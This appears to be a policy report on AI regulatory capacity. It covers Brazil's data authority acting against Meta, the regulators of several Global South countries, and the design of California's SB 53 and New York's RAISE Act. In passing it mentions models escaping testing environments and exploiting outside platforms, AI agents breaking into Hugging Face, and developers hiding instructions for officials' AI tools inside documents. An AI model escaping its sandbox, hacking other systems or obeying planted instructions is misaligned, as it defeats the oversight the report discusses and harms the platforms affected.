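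UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, offers governments a detailed assessment instead of a ranking. Its *Readiness assessment methodology* covers law, society, the economy, science and education, and technology. According to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*, UNESCO hires national experts to carry out the assessment, which includes the technical capacities of officials and institutions. Índice Latam explains that public sector participants fill in a questionnaire, workshops add views from companies and civil society, and a final report recommends reforms. A government can learn more about its weaknesses from this than from a score, but officials assessing their own institutions may be too generous or may not know what they lack.

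The UN Development Programme's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 national assessments to find out which shortage is holding each country back, and doesn't rank them. This is more useful than a ranking to a regulator that has money for five new posts and needs to know whether to hire engineers, lawyers or inspectors.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) covers staffing most directly. Its framework has 25 criteria in five categories. One criterion is whether the responsible body has a clear mandate, staff, expertise, stable funding and independence. Another is whether the policy accounts for its own administrative costs, technical infrastructure and workforce needs. An evaluator scores each criterion from 1 (no relevant provision) to 5 (a fully specified provision) and must cite the official text that supports the score.

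Institutional capacity makes up only about 3.3 percent of the overall score, though, because it is one of six criteria in one of five equally weighted categories. A country with the lowest possible mark for it and perfect marks for everything else would still score 4.87 out of 5. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend reporting each category separately because a high total can hide such a weakness. They also note that the framework assesses what a policy says and doesn't estimate how well anyone enforces it. A government that promises 100 inspectors could therefore score well without hiring them.

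### Brazil's order against Meta

Brazil's National Data Protection Authority, the ANPD, enforces a general data protection law similar to the EU's. Meta, which had 102 million active Facebook users in Brazil, announced that from 26 June 2024 it could use publicly available information from its users to train generative AI. The ANPD opened an inspection on its own initiative, without needing a complaint.

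On 2 July the agency ordered Meta to suspend the training immediately. Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* puts the penalty for disobeying at 50,000 reais a day, roughly $9,000. Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* describes the four parts of the agency's reasoning.

The first concerned Meta's legal basis, "legitimate interest", which lets a company use personal data without consent if people could reasonably expect the use. The ANPD doubted that people who had posted family photographs years earlier expected Meta to train an AI model on them. Posts can also reveal someone's religion, politics or sex life, and Brazilian law doesn't allow companies to use such sensitive data on this ground.

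The ANPD also found that Meta had told users too little and had made it too hard to refuse. Its staff compared Meta's practices in Brazil and Europe. European users got emails and app notifications, while Brazilians had to find the change in Meta's privacy centre and then go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. The new policy also didn't explain how the training served the interests of children, as Brazilian law requires, or include any measures to reduce the risks to them.

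Hardly any of this required a machine-learning engineer. The agency needed lawyers who knew the data law well and staff who could read a privacy policy, click through an app and count the steps. It didn't need access to the model or any computing power. The comparison with Europe was clever because it showed that Meta could do better, so the agency didn't have to work out what was technically feasible.

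The order also made Meta responsible for closing the information gap, since the company now had a strong reason to explain its training process. The ANPD said it suspended the training before investigating because the issue was technically complex and users knew much less than the company. An agency that waits to act until it fully understands a training process may wait for years.

Meta asked the agency to reconsider. On 10 July the ANPD refused, because Meta had described some improvements but hadn't given dates or shown that any were in place. But the agency accepted that the original deadline was technically unfeasible and gave Meta five more working days to prove that it had stopped. TRPlane reports that Meta temporarily halted its AI assistant in Brazil in response to the order.

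The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August after Meta submitted a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before the training began. It also agreed to make opting out easier, including for people who don't use its platforms but whose data might appear there. The agency kept the ban on using data from anyone under 18.

These changes were real, but the agency's limited technical expertise mattered more at the end of the case than at the beginning. Meta promised to replace identifying details with codes before training and to protect the model against attacks that could reveal whose data it had used. Checking such promises takes people who can inspect a training pipeline. The agency didn't explain in its published decision how Meta would keep children's data out, which is hard because many children lie about their age and appear in their parents'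 photographs. Nor did it say whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' data and, if so, what would happen to that data.

The daily fine can't have been Meta's main worry. Even if Meta had ignored the order for all 59 days, it would have owed about 3 million reais, or a little over half a million dollars. Access to one of its largest markets was worth far more, and open defiance could have led to harsher measures from the courts. The case therefore suggests that a modest agency can be credible if it acts quickly, on clear legal grounds, against a company that wants to stay in the country. It is weaker evidence that such an agency can find hidden risks, because Meta had already published its new policy.

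### A larger agency with more to do

The ANPD had 50 staff in 2021 and 157 in 2025, according to its own presentation. Including contractors and interns, it had 218 workers in September 2025. These totals cover all of its data protection work, so only some of those people deal with AI. By November 2025, the agency had opened three times as many supervisory proceedings that year as in all of 2024, according to Lefosse, a Brazilian law firm. Staff numbers had grown by only 11 percent, so either the staff had become much more productive or the typical case had become smaller.

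A law of February 2026 turned Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, into a full regulatory agency with technical, decision-making and financial autonomy, according to the ANPD. *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (Presidência da República, 2026) will put its specialists on the same pay scale as those at Brazil's older regulators for aviation, electricity and telecommunications. This is a sensible way for a young agency to compete for staff, although AI companies will still pay more.

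The Brazilian government has also created 200 permanent specialist posts for the agency. The agency can fill them only through a public examination, and MLex's *Brazil data agency seeks to hold public service exam* (2026) reports that in May it was still asking for permission to hold one. In the meantime it can use temporary staff, and it has run a selection process for up to 213 of them, more than the 157 staff it had in 2025. Palhares and Villela (2026) estimate in *Cronologia* that the workforce could pass 400.

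But the agency's duties are growing too. It now enforces Brazil's law on protecting children online, and the Senate's version of the AI bill would have it coordinate AI regulation across all sector regulators. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that Congress had put off the vote on the bill until after the elections. On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

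Brazil may also hear from too few technologists when it writes its rules. ANPD's *Nota Técnica 12* (2026) breaks down by profession the 54 individuals who answered the agency's consultation on AI. Eighteen were lawyers and two were systems analysts or developers. Another 23 didn't state a profession, and the breakdown leaves out organisations, so the imbalance may be smaller than it looks. Still, because ANPD's best-known AI case depended on legal argument, the agency could easily keep hiring and consulting mostly lawyers.

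### India, Chile, Kenya and Rwanda

The other four countries have chosen quite different arrangements.

| Country | Main body or bodies | Binding rules that reach AI | Who helped write or fund the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Data protection agency | Data protection law; AI bill pending | Government and Congress, with public consultation |
| India | Data Protection Board; a safety institute spread across research centres | Data protection law, taking effect in phases | Committee led by an Indian academic |
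| Chile | New data protection agency | New data protection law | Government, after a UNESCO assessment |
| Kenya | Data protection commissioner | Data protection law | Government, with German development aid |
| Rwanda | ICT ministry; data protection office | Data protection law | Government, with German aid and a foreign nonprofit |

India has the most technical talent of the four and has given its AI bodies the least power. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drafted them. The binding duties come from the data protection law, which a four-member board will enforce.

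In January 2025, the Indian government announced an AI Safety Institute to coordinate projects at universities and research centres. This arrangement avoids most of the hiring problems described earlier, because professors can work on AI safety without leaving their university posts. But researchers on grants choose subjects they can publish on, and none of them is on call to read developers' incident reports. The institute also can't require developers to give it access to their models.

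India could pay for more AI oversight by changing its spending priorities. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, had more than 38,000 graphics processors on its computing portal by March 2026. When the cabinet approved the mission in 2024, it set aside about 20 crore rupees (around $2.5 million) for safe and trusted AI, or 0.2 percent of the 10,372 crore total. A slightly larger share could pay for a serious testing team, and the computing power is already available.

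Chile was the first country to complete UNESCO's assessment, as Índice Latam notes, but it has the lowest governance score of the five. The low score may partly reflect when its laws take effect. In May 2024 the government introduced an AI bill to be enforced by a data protection agency that didn't exist yet. Congress created the agency later that year in a separate law, which was due to take full effect in December 2026, so the agency will still be learning its basic job when the first AI cases arrive.

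Chile has moved faster as a buyer of AI. Adams and colleagues describe a 2023 directive that guides officials through buying AI, from defining the problem to managing the contract. It covers bias, data protection and algorithmic auditing, and does not require a new agency. They count it among notable procurement mandates, although it is titled as a set of recommendations. Only 26 percent of countries have any framework for buying AI fairly and accountably, so Chile is ahead of most.

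Kenya's data protection commissioner has had a harder time than Brazil's authority. In May 2023 the office told Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, to stop scanning Kenyans' irises in exchange for cryptocurrency. The scanning continued until August, when the interior ministry, which had the police behind it, suspended it. A civil society group brought a case against the company, and in May 2025 the High Court ordered it to delete the data.

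Rwanda has a national AI policy, a data protection law and the best governance score of the five. Its data protection office is part of the National Cyber Security Authority. This gives the small office technical colleagues it badly needs, but may make it awkward for the office to investigate the state's own surveillance.

Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that 35 governments had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights, such as biometric surveillance. The list includes Brazil, Chile, India and Kenya, along with Britain, Germany and the United States. Rwanda is not on the list, but the researchers warn that cases may go unreported in places with little independent scrutiny.

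### Institutions that only look right

One worry is that these institutions are mostly for show. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013), in *Looking Like a State*, call this isomorphic mimicry. A government copies the outward form of an institution that works elsewhere, such as its laws and organisation chart, and the resemblance hides the new institution's inability to do the job. Donors see the new agency and keep paying, and officials get credit for reform.

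They describe a second problem, premature load bearing, in which governments and donors expect too much of a new institution too soon. If it keeps failing at tasks that are too hard, it loses political support and the chance to learn. An earlier version of the paper, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), estimated that countries such as Haiti or Liberia would need many decades to reach India's administrative capability and millennia to reach Singapore's. These estimates extrapolate from slow past progress and shouldn't be taken literally, but they are a useful warning to anyone who expects an AI regulator to work two years after its founding law.

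A simple test for mimicry is whether a company has ever changed its behaviour because the agency told it to. Brazil's authority passes, and Kenya's passes partly at best. India's safety institute can't pass, but its role is openly voluntary, so it isn't pretending to be a regulator. Chile's agency is too new to judge.

Rwanda is the most difficult case. It scores very high for the institutions it has on paper, but the index has little information on whether they have enforced anything against an AI company. However, much of Rwanda's AI policy is about using the technology for development. A country that mainly wants AI to improve its clinics and schools isn't necessarily faking regulation when it publishes a strategy for doing so. If there is mimicry, it may arise because rankings count such a strategy as evidence of oversight.

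It is also hard to tell a fake institution from a young one using this theory. In 2021 the ANPD had 50 people and a law modelled largely on Europe's, and an observer could reasonably have called it mimicry. Three years later the agency used that law against Meta. The similarity to European law helped because the agency could point to what Meta already did for Europeans. Copying a foreign law can therefore be an easy way to start, provided that the government keeps hiring people who can use it.

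Brazil better fits the description of "premature load bearing", in which an organisation is given duties before it has the capacity to perform them. The ANPD (2026) cites the "substantial" growth in its duties as a reason for reorganising. It became responsible for children's online safety before it could fill its 200 new posts, and it may next have to coordinate AI regulation. If it does all of this badly, developers will notice, and it could lose the reputation it won in 2024.

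Nor is any of this peculiar to poor countries, as the missing American AI plans and the EU's short-staffed AI Office show.

### Who pays for the strategies

Foreign donors and advisers have helped with many AI strategies in Africa. The German development agency GIZ supported the drafting of Rwanda's policy and Kenya's strategy, and The Future Society, an international nonprofit, worked with Rwandan officials on the policy. The Gates Foundation has partnered with Rwanda and Nigeria on "AI scaling hubs", which Iida and colleagues count among the region's main developments. When Nigeria was preparing its strategy in 2024, its digital ministry named the technology companies Google, Meta and Microsoft among the early funders of its AI programme.

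Outsiders also pay for much of the measuring. Canadian and British development funds supported Adams and colleagues' index. Oxford Insights, a consultancy that ranks governments on AI readiness, also advises many of them and invites countries to submit evidence for its next ranking. Because it sells advice on readiness, it benefits when governments worry about their rank, though that doesn't make the scores wrong.

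It is much harder to show that this money changes what a strategy contains. Governments may want the same things as their donors, and a ministry that asks for help with an AI strategy has probably already decided to promote AI. The clearest evidence comes from Vilas Dhar, who heads a US donor, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. In a foreword to the index, he admits that funders have preferred curricula, conferences and literacy campaigns because these are "measurable, fundable, and less contested". They have been slower to fund oversight bodies and ways for people to seek redress.

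Spending patterns fit this account, since more than twice as many countries run training courses as have independent oversight bodies. But courses are also cheaper than agencies, so governments might have made the same choice with their own money. Iida and colleagues found that 29 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa had published an AI strategy or were preparing one. Thirteen include a commitment to monitor risks, but only four set out a detailed method for assessing them.

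Nigeria's Gates hub, for example, aims to speed up the use of AI in health, education and agriculture, which may do a great deal of good. But if donors pay for AI in clinics and nobody pays for a person who can check it, regulators will have more AI to supervise without any more capacity to do so. Donors could fix this quite cheaply by spending a fixed share of each project, perhaps 5 percent, on independent testers who answer to the regulator.

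When a government has its AI strategy drafted abroad, it loses access to the reasoning behind the strategy once the drafters leave, as happens with consultants anywhere. It can reduce this loss by funding some of the work itself. Ethiopia, for example, set aside 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million) for AI and has an Artificial Intelligence Institute. That money is mainly for developing and using AI, but it pays for local engineers whom a future regulator could at least consult.

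### Is the shortage of specialists the real problem?

Researchers who study the Global South disagree about how much a lack of specialists explains. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) calls state capacity the binding constraint on auditing AI there, because governments introduce systems that the institutions supporting them can't keep up with. It recommends training and employing evaluators in the regions where the systems run, and argues that people who work elsewhere miss problems that are obvious locally.

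Adams and colleagues, whose research centre is in South Africa, put more weight on economic dependence. Many governments want investment and need infrastructure that a few foreign companies control, so they hesitate to pass binding rules. Dhar makes the point more strongly, saying that what these countries lack is bargaining power. Peru has written binding rules on a wide range of AI uses, which suggests legal skill isn't the main obstacle.

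If bargaining power is what matters, large markets should be able to make technology companies comply even with few specialists, and small ones should struggle even with good staff. Brazil's success against Meta fits this prediction, as does a case in Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people. In July 2024, Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million over WhatsApp's privacy practices, partly for treating Nigerians worse than Europeans. Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025, and both services remained available.

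Neither case required anyone to test an AI model, and the Nigerian case, which wasn't about AI, took more than three years to investigate. Market size gave both agencies the power to make Meta respond, but they couldn't have used that power to determine whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in Hausa. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* is right that capacity is the limit for questions like this, because even a government with enough bargaining power to get an answer from a developer needs specialists to judge it.

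A government in the Global South may also need different specialists from those in London or Brussels. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme, in another foreword to the index, notes that most governments encounter AI mainly as adopters. A Kenyan regulator has good reason to check how a model performs in Swahili, whether a lending app misjudges people without formal jobs, and how companies treat the workers who label their training data. Few foreign evaluators are likely to do this work, and much of it requires statisticians, linguists and labour inspectors more than machine-learning researchers. The regulator has little reason to repeat British tests of whether a frontier model can break into computers.

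Data protection law is a good starting point for an agency with few specialists because it already covers many uses of AI. Ethiopia's 2024 law, for example, lets people contest decisions that a computer makes alone and ask for a human to intervene. But data protection law covers only some of the harm, since a chatbot can give dangerous medical advice without misusing anyone's personal data.

### Sharing specialists across borders

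Small countries lack a market as large as Brazil's and as many engineers as India has. Rwanda, for example, has about 14 million people, so an AI developer could leave the country without losing much. Working together could help with both problems, because a bloc of ten countries is a more important market and can share a laboratory.

Sharing evaluations between countries could greatly reduce the staff time they require. Suppose ten countries each want to evaluate the same health chatbot and, as in the earlier staffing calculation, a full evaluation takes 40 person-weeks. Working separately, they would need 400 person-weeks, or ten full-time staff. If a shared team did the evaluation once and each country spent another three person-weeks checking it in local languages and clinics, the total would be 70 person-weeks, or less than two staff. If local conditions differed so much that each country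 needed 20 person-weeks of its own, the total would be 240 person-weeks, or six staff.

African medicines regulators already pool their specialists. Since 2013, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia have shared the work of assessing new drugs through a scheme called ZAZIBONA, which other southern African countries later joined. Assessors from different agencies review an application together, and each country then makes its own legal decision. This lets countries share scarce skills across borders while keeping the power to approve or refuse a drug, which governments rarely give up.

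An AI version would be harder to set up, because most AI arrives through an app or software update and, unlike a new drug, needs no prior approval. The countries would also need similar enough laws to ask developers the same questions, and someone would have to pay. If the money came from donors or technology companies, the shared laboratory would have the same problem as the strategies.

So far, governments have done more to plan cooperation than to pool their expertise. The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in 2024, and Kenya's national strategy cites it as a framework for responsible use. Adams and colleagues want countries in the Global South to cooperate so that they can negotiate international standards instead of importing them. Kenya is the only country in Sub-Saharan Africa in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, so it can learn testing methods there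 and pass them on to other countries. As a small first project, Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and Rwanda could write a common set of Swahili test questions and each provide one or two evaluators to run them.

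## Can rules be written so that an agency with little skill can enforce them?

A government that can't hire, buy or borrow enough specialists can instead pass a law that takes less skill to enforce. A police officer with a speed camera doesn't need to know how an engine works. Legislators have tried several ways to write such laws for AI, but most reduce the skill needed at one stage by leaving the difficult judgement to somebody else or to a later date.

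### Making developers publish and report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Neither state has to approve a model before release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul thought New York's original bill lacked "adequate specificity" and signed amendments in March 2026 to align it with California's law.

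| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Same |
| Developers with full duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
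| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who pays for the work | The state | Large developers |

The California details come from the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York details come from the Assembly's version of the amendments, published by the New York State Senate.

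A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, such as how it decides whether a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

Having developers write their own safety rules saves officials a lot of work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on which SB 53 builds, called this approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and requires the government to verify what they say. An official with no technical training can check that a framework exists and covers all ten subjects.

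Judging the quality of a developer's framework takes an expert, and in California the expert's opinion might make no difference. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, to follow its own framework and not to mislead anyone about it. It sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can comply by openly adopting a weak plan and following it. New York's text requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each subject, which gives officials better grounds for rejecting a vague framework but not for rejecting a weak one.

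The first allegation of a breach came from outside government. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. Fortune also reports that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because companies can "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice.

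Disclosure let a small nonprofit find a possible breach at no cost to the state. But the attorney general would still need technical advice to decide whether there was a breach, because on OpenAI's reading the answer depends on how autonomous the model is. Developers also have a reason to write vague frameworks, since vague promises are harder to break.

Watchdogs can't help with the confidential summaries, because only officials see them. To handle the summaries and incident reports, the governor's budget proposed two positions at the Office of Emergency Services, at $618,000 a year, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). That is one fewer than it proposed at the same office to help cities and counties plan pet evacuations. The budget also proposed eight positions for the state's Justice Department, which enforces SB 53.

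Under the earlier staffing assumptions, two people have 80 working weeks a year between them. If seven large developers each sent four summaries and each summary took a week to read, reading would take 28 weeks. The remaining 52 would be enough to investigate 13 incidents at four weeks each. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Two people can probably do the job only because SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly.

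Late amendments to California's AI safety law limited some kinds of incident to those causing actual harm and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An agency needs little skill to establish that somebody died. But the law then did not cover the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, an omission that the law's author, Scott Wiener, calls a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A definition based on injuries leaves out near misses, which are often what regulators learn most from.

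The penalties are also small. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company with full duties. By the deterrence formula, even perfect detection would prevent only breaches that gain a company less than the fine, unless the state could prove many violations at once.

California is already moving beyond disclosure. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his administration recommended state safety standards, compulsory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* favors the existing law, SB 53, because it leaves room for experiments and responds to demonstrated risks. Ziosi and colleagues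 see SB 53 as a first step that gathers evidence for later policy, so the new proposals don't necessarily mean it failed. But officials need much more skill to set standards and order shutdowns than to collect documents, so disclosure may have postponed California's need for specialists by only a year or two.

### Thresholds that are easy to check

A threshold spares officials from deciding which models are dangerous. Under SB 53, a company should be able to work out before training whether a threshold will apply to it, the calculation should be simple, and someone other than the developer should be able to verify it. Revenue does well on all three criteria because companies have accounts and auditors. Training compute does well only on the first two. Reuel and colleagues found no method for verifying large training runs, so officials mostly have to trust the developer's figure.

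California counts the computing used in later training as well as in the original run. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. Including later training partly addresses Caputo's objection to compute thresholds, but the count still leaves out the computing a model does while answering.

A computing threshold can also become a poorer guide to risk as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of capability halves every year, then in three years developers could match a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today with 1.25 × 10²⁵, far below the threshold. Cheaper chips would also push a larger number of harmless models above it. A revenue threshold has a different weakness, since a well-funded start-up could build a very capable model before it sold much. In California, the start-up would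 have to publish a basic report on the model but not a safety framework.

Somebody has to keep the thresholds in these rules up to date. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update them by regulation, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The European Commission has more freedom, because it can designate a model as a systemic risk even if the model falls below the compute threshold. That is a better safeguard against outdated thresholds, but it needs staff who can recognise such a model.

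### Making the developer prove its case

Under a disclosure law, the state has to show that a developer did something wrong. Licensing reverses this burden, as it does for medicines. The company can't sell its product until it shows the product is safe enough, so an official can refuse a license because the evidence is too weak, without having to discover a hidden danger.

The best-known example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. In 1960 an American company applied to sell it, and the FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer. Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects, but kept telling the company that its safety evidence was inadequate. The drug still wasn't on sale in the United States when the harm became clear in other countries.

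Kelsey had a medical degree and a doctorate in pharmacology, though. Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale automatically if the agency didn't object within a set period, so a reviewer who couldn't recognise weak evidence would probably have let it through. More recently, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX without properly understanding MCAS. Licensing spares an agency much of the work of finding evidence, but its officials still have to judge what they receive. Officials who can't will tend to approve whatever looks professional, or block everything until politicians intervene.

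AI would be harder to license than drugs. Medicines regulators know what a good trial looks like, but there is no agreed equivalent for frontier models, and existing tests keep becoming inadequate as models improve. Developers also change their models all the time, whereas a drug's formula stays the same after approval. The agency would need technical skill to decide which changes require a new licence.

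New York has a requirement that resembles a licence but takes very little skill to run. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, and the office doesn't assess the model's safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Still, named contacts are useful to a regulator that would otherwise not know whom to ask.

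### Leaving the judgement to courts and insurers

Governments could also rely on liability instead of an AI regulator. Besides the argument about scattered knowledge, *Law Proofing the Future* gives a practical reason for this. Making a regulation in the United States has become so slow and legally risky that agencies increasingly avoid it and issue informal guidance, which is less accountable. Courts can instead apply old principles, such as those on fraud and negligence, to each new technology.

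A negligence case still needs technical evidence about what a careful developer would have done. Legislators can reduce this need by imposing strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm its model causes even if the developer was careful. The court then only has to decide whether the model caused the harm. Causation is easier to establish when an AI agent wipes a hospital's records than when a criminal combines advice from three chatbots and a textbook.

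Liability works badly when the damage could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can't lose more than $2 billion, so its expected loss is only $2 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster, even though society would benefit from spending up to $10 million a year.

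Compulsory insurance could close this gap, because the premium for full cover would have to be at least $10 million. It would reward safety only if the insurer could tell careful developers from careless ones, since otherwise every developer would pay the same premium. But insurers can pay market salaries for evaluators, which governments can't.

Insurers also need records of past losses to calculate a price, and AI has no history of catastrophes. Nineteenth-century insurers of steam boilers employed their own inspectors, who learned what made boilers dangerous because boilers exploded often enough to show them. California's annual summary of AI incidents won't help much, because it will be anonymised and an insurer needs to know which developer had the incident.

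### Borrowing another regulator's decision

Smaller medicines regulators often avoid repeating work that a larger one has already done. The World Health Organization calls this practice reliance, and its 2021 guidance lets an authority give significant weight to another's assessment while remaining responsible for its own decision. The smaller authority can skip most of the laboratory and clinical review, but it has to confirm that the product on its own market is the same one and consider whether local conditions change the risks.

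California and New York have a limited version of this for incident reports. Both let their offices accept a federal reporting rule that is at least "substantially equivalent" to their own, and developers can then comply by following the federal rule. California doesn't need that rule to require any report to the state, so its officials could end up knowing less than before. New York avoids this by making developers send it copies. Comparing the rules is mainly legal work, and the offices must keep doing it, because they have to withdraw their acceptance if the federal rule becomes weaker.

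Relying on foreign regulators would help a small country far more if it could adopt their decisions that a model was safe, but hardly anyone makes such decisions. Neither the EU nor Britain approves general-purpose models before release. If Britain reports a danger, other countries can act on it, but they can't assume a model is safe just because Britain hasn't reported one.

It is also harder to confirm that the product tested abroad is the same as the one used at home. Two hospitals may use the same model with different instructions, data and languages, and one version may give dangerous advice while the other does not. A country that relies on a foreign test therefore needs at least one person who can tell whether the test covered the system in its own hospitals.

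### AI tools for officials

An agency can use AI to get more done with the staff it has. SB 53 requires developers to publish important changes to their frameworks within 30 days, and even a simple program could flag every altered sentence. A language model could compare 30 developers' answers to the same question and list the claims made without evidence. California already plans to use generative AI to help estimate what proposed laws would cost, according to *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026).

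The hypothetical agency from the staffing calculation needed 15 people. If AI cut the time for reading each of its 40 safety reports from three weeks to one, the agency would save 80 person-weeks, or the work of two people. If AI halved the time for its ten evaluations, it would save 200 person-weeks, or the work of five people. Testing offers the larger saving, but mistakes there are also harder to notice, because an AI tool that tests a dangerous model badly can produce the same result as a good test of a safe one.

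Officials can measure a reading tool's reliability by planting errors in old reports. If they plant 20 and the tool finds 17, it misses 15 percent of that kind of error. But someone has to know which errors would matter in a real report, and the agency has to repeat the check whenever the vendor changes the model.

Officials who use a developer's own model to check its reports create the conflict of interest described earlier, and switching to a rival's model would send the developer's secrets to a competitor's computers. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit the confidential summaries to staff who need to see them, which should rule out pasting them into an ordinary chatbot. A developer could also hide instructions to the tool in a document that officials will feed into it.

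An agency can reduce these risks by running an open-weight model on its own computers and checking important conclusions with a second model from a different company. It would need a few good engineers to set this up. AI tools could let five specialists do the work of ten, but they are much less useful to an agency that has no specialists.

### Should the staff or the law come first?

All these designs still require some skilled work, so governments have to decide when to hire. Some argue that governments should build capacity before passing demanding laws. If nobody enforces a law in its first years, companies learn that they can ignore it, and careful companies lose money to careless ones. Others argue that legislatures rarely pay for a team with nothing to enforce, and that good people won't join one. Gailmard and Patty's model gives this second view some support, because in the model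 officials become experts only if they expect to use what they learn.

California's experience with an earlier law supports building capacity first. In 2023 the legislature told the Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system in state government. Siegel Singh recounts that the department polled agencies through two emails and reported that there were none, although the state's unemployment programme was using an algorithm to score how likely applications were to be fraudulent. Some of Siegel Singh's other examples, such as a chatbot for students, are less obviously high-risk, so part of the dispute may be about definitions. But a difference in definitions does not easily explain why the fraud score was left out. The same department now has to review SB 53's thresholds every year.

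SB 53's history offers some support to both sides. The Justice Department told legislators that it couldn't do the work without new money, and the budget proposal for its eight positions came only after the law passed. Without the law, neither the department nor the Office of Emergency Services would have had a reason to ask for funding. The law also attracted at least one specialist to the Office of Emergency Services, Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*. However, the proposed funding was for the budget year starting in July 2026, six months after the law took effect. The Senate committee's agenda also notes that the bill's original estimate left out the Office of Emergency Services' costs because of late amendments. Legislators therefore voted on the duties without an estimate of what that office would need.

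Other states may repeat this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also centre on safety frameworks.

The European Union had much longer to prepare and still wasn't ready. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI inside products that already had their own safety laws. The EU has now postponed the first group to December 2027 and the second to August 2028 (*Regulating AI Agents*). Late technical standards were a main cause. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and European standards bodies were supposed to turn such phrases into specific requirements. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law, which would also spare national authorities many difficult judgements.

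The EU meant its standards to reduce the expertise regulators need, but writing them required other experts who were also scarce. The standards bodies rely on committees of volunteers, many from industry, and the Commission had wanted the standards by 2025. Hiring more inspectors wouldn't have prevented the delay, which is evidence against the idea that a legal deadline will produce the necessary expertise in time. Companies may also have learned to wait, because those that prepared early for August 2026 spent money sooner than they needed to.

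On the other hand, the AI Act created the AI Office and gave it a reason to recruit. Britain's larger institute got money and staff without such a law, but that took unusually strong support from successive prime ministers, which most governments can't count on.

The most practical answer is probably to introduce duties in the order in which an agency can enforce them. Registration, publication and incident reports can start almost immediately. Duties that require officials to judge a model's safety should start later, once the standards exist and the agency has filled the most important posts. A government that dislikes the law could delay these duties by leaving the posts empty, so the legislature should set a final date for them to start and secure the funding in advance.

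New York comes closest to this. Its office can add reporting requirements by regulation and charge large developers for its costs. The Institute for Progress assumed a cost of $350,000 per employee for Washington, and at that rate a team of 15 would cost $5.25 million a year. If seven developers split this equally, each would pay $750,000, or 0.15 percent of revenue for a company that only just qualified. New York could therefore fund the team without asking taxpayers for more, but it would still have to persuade 15 specialists to work for a financial regulator.
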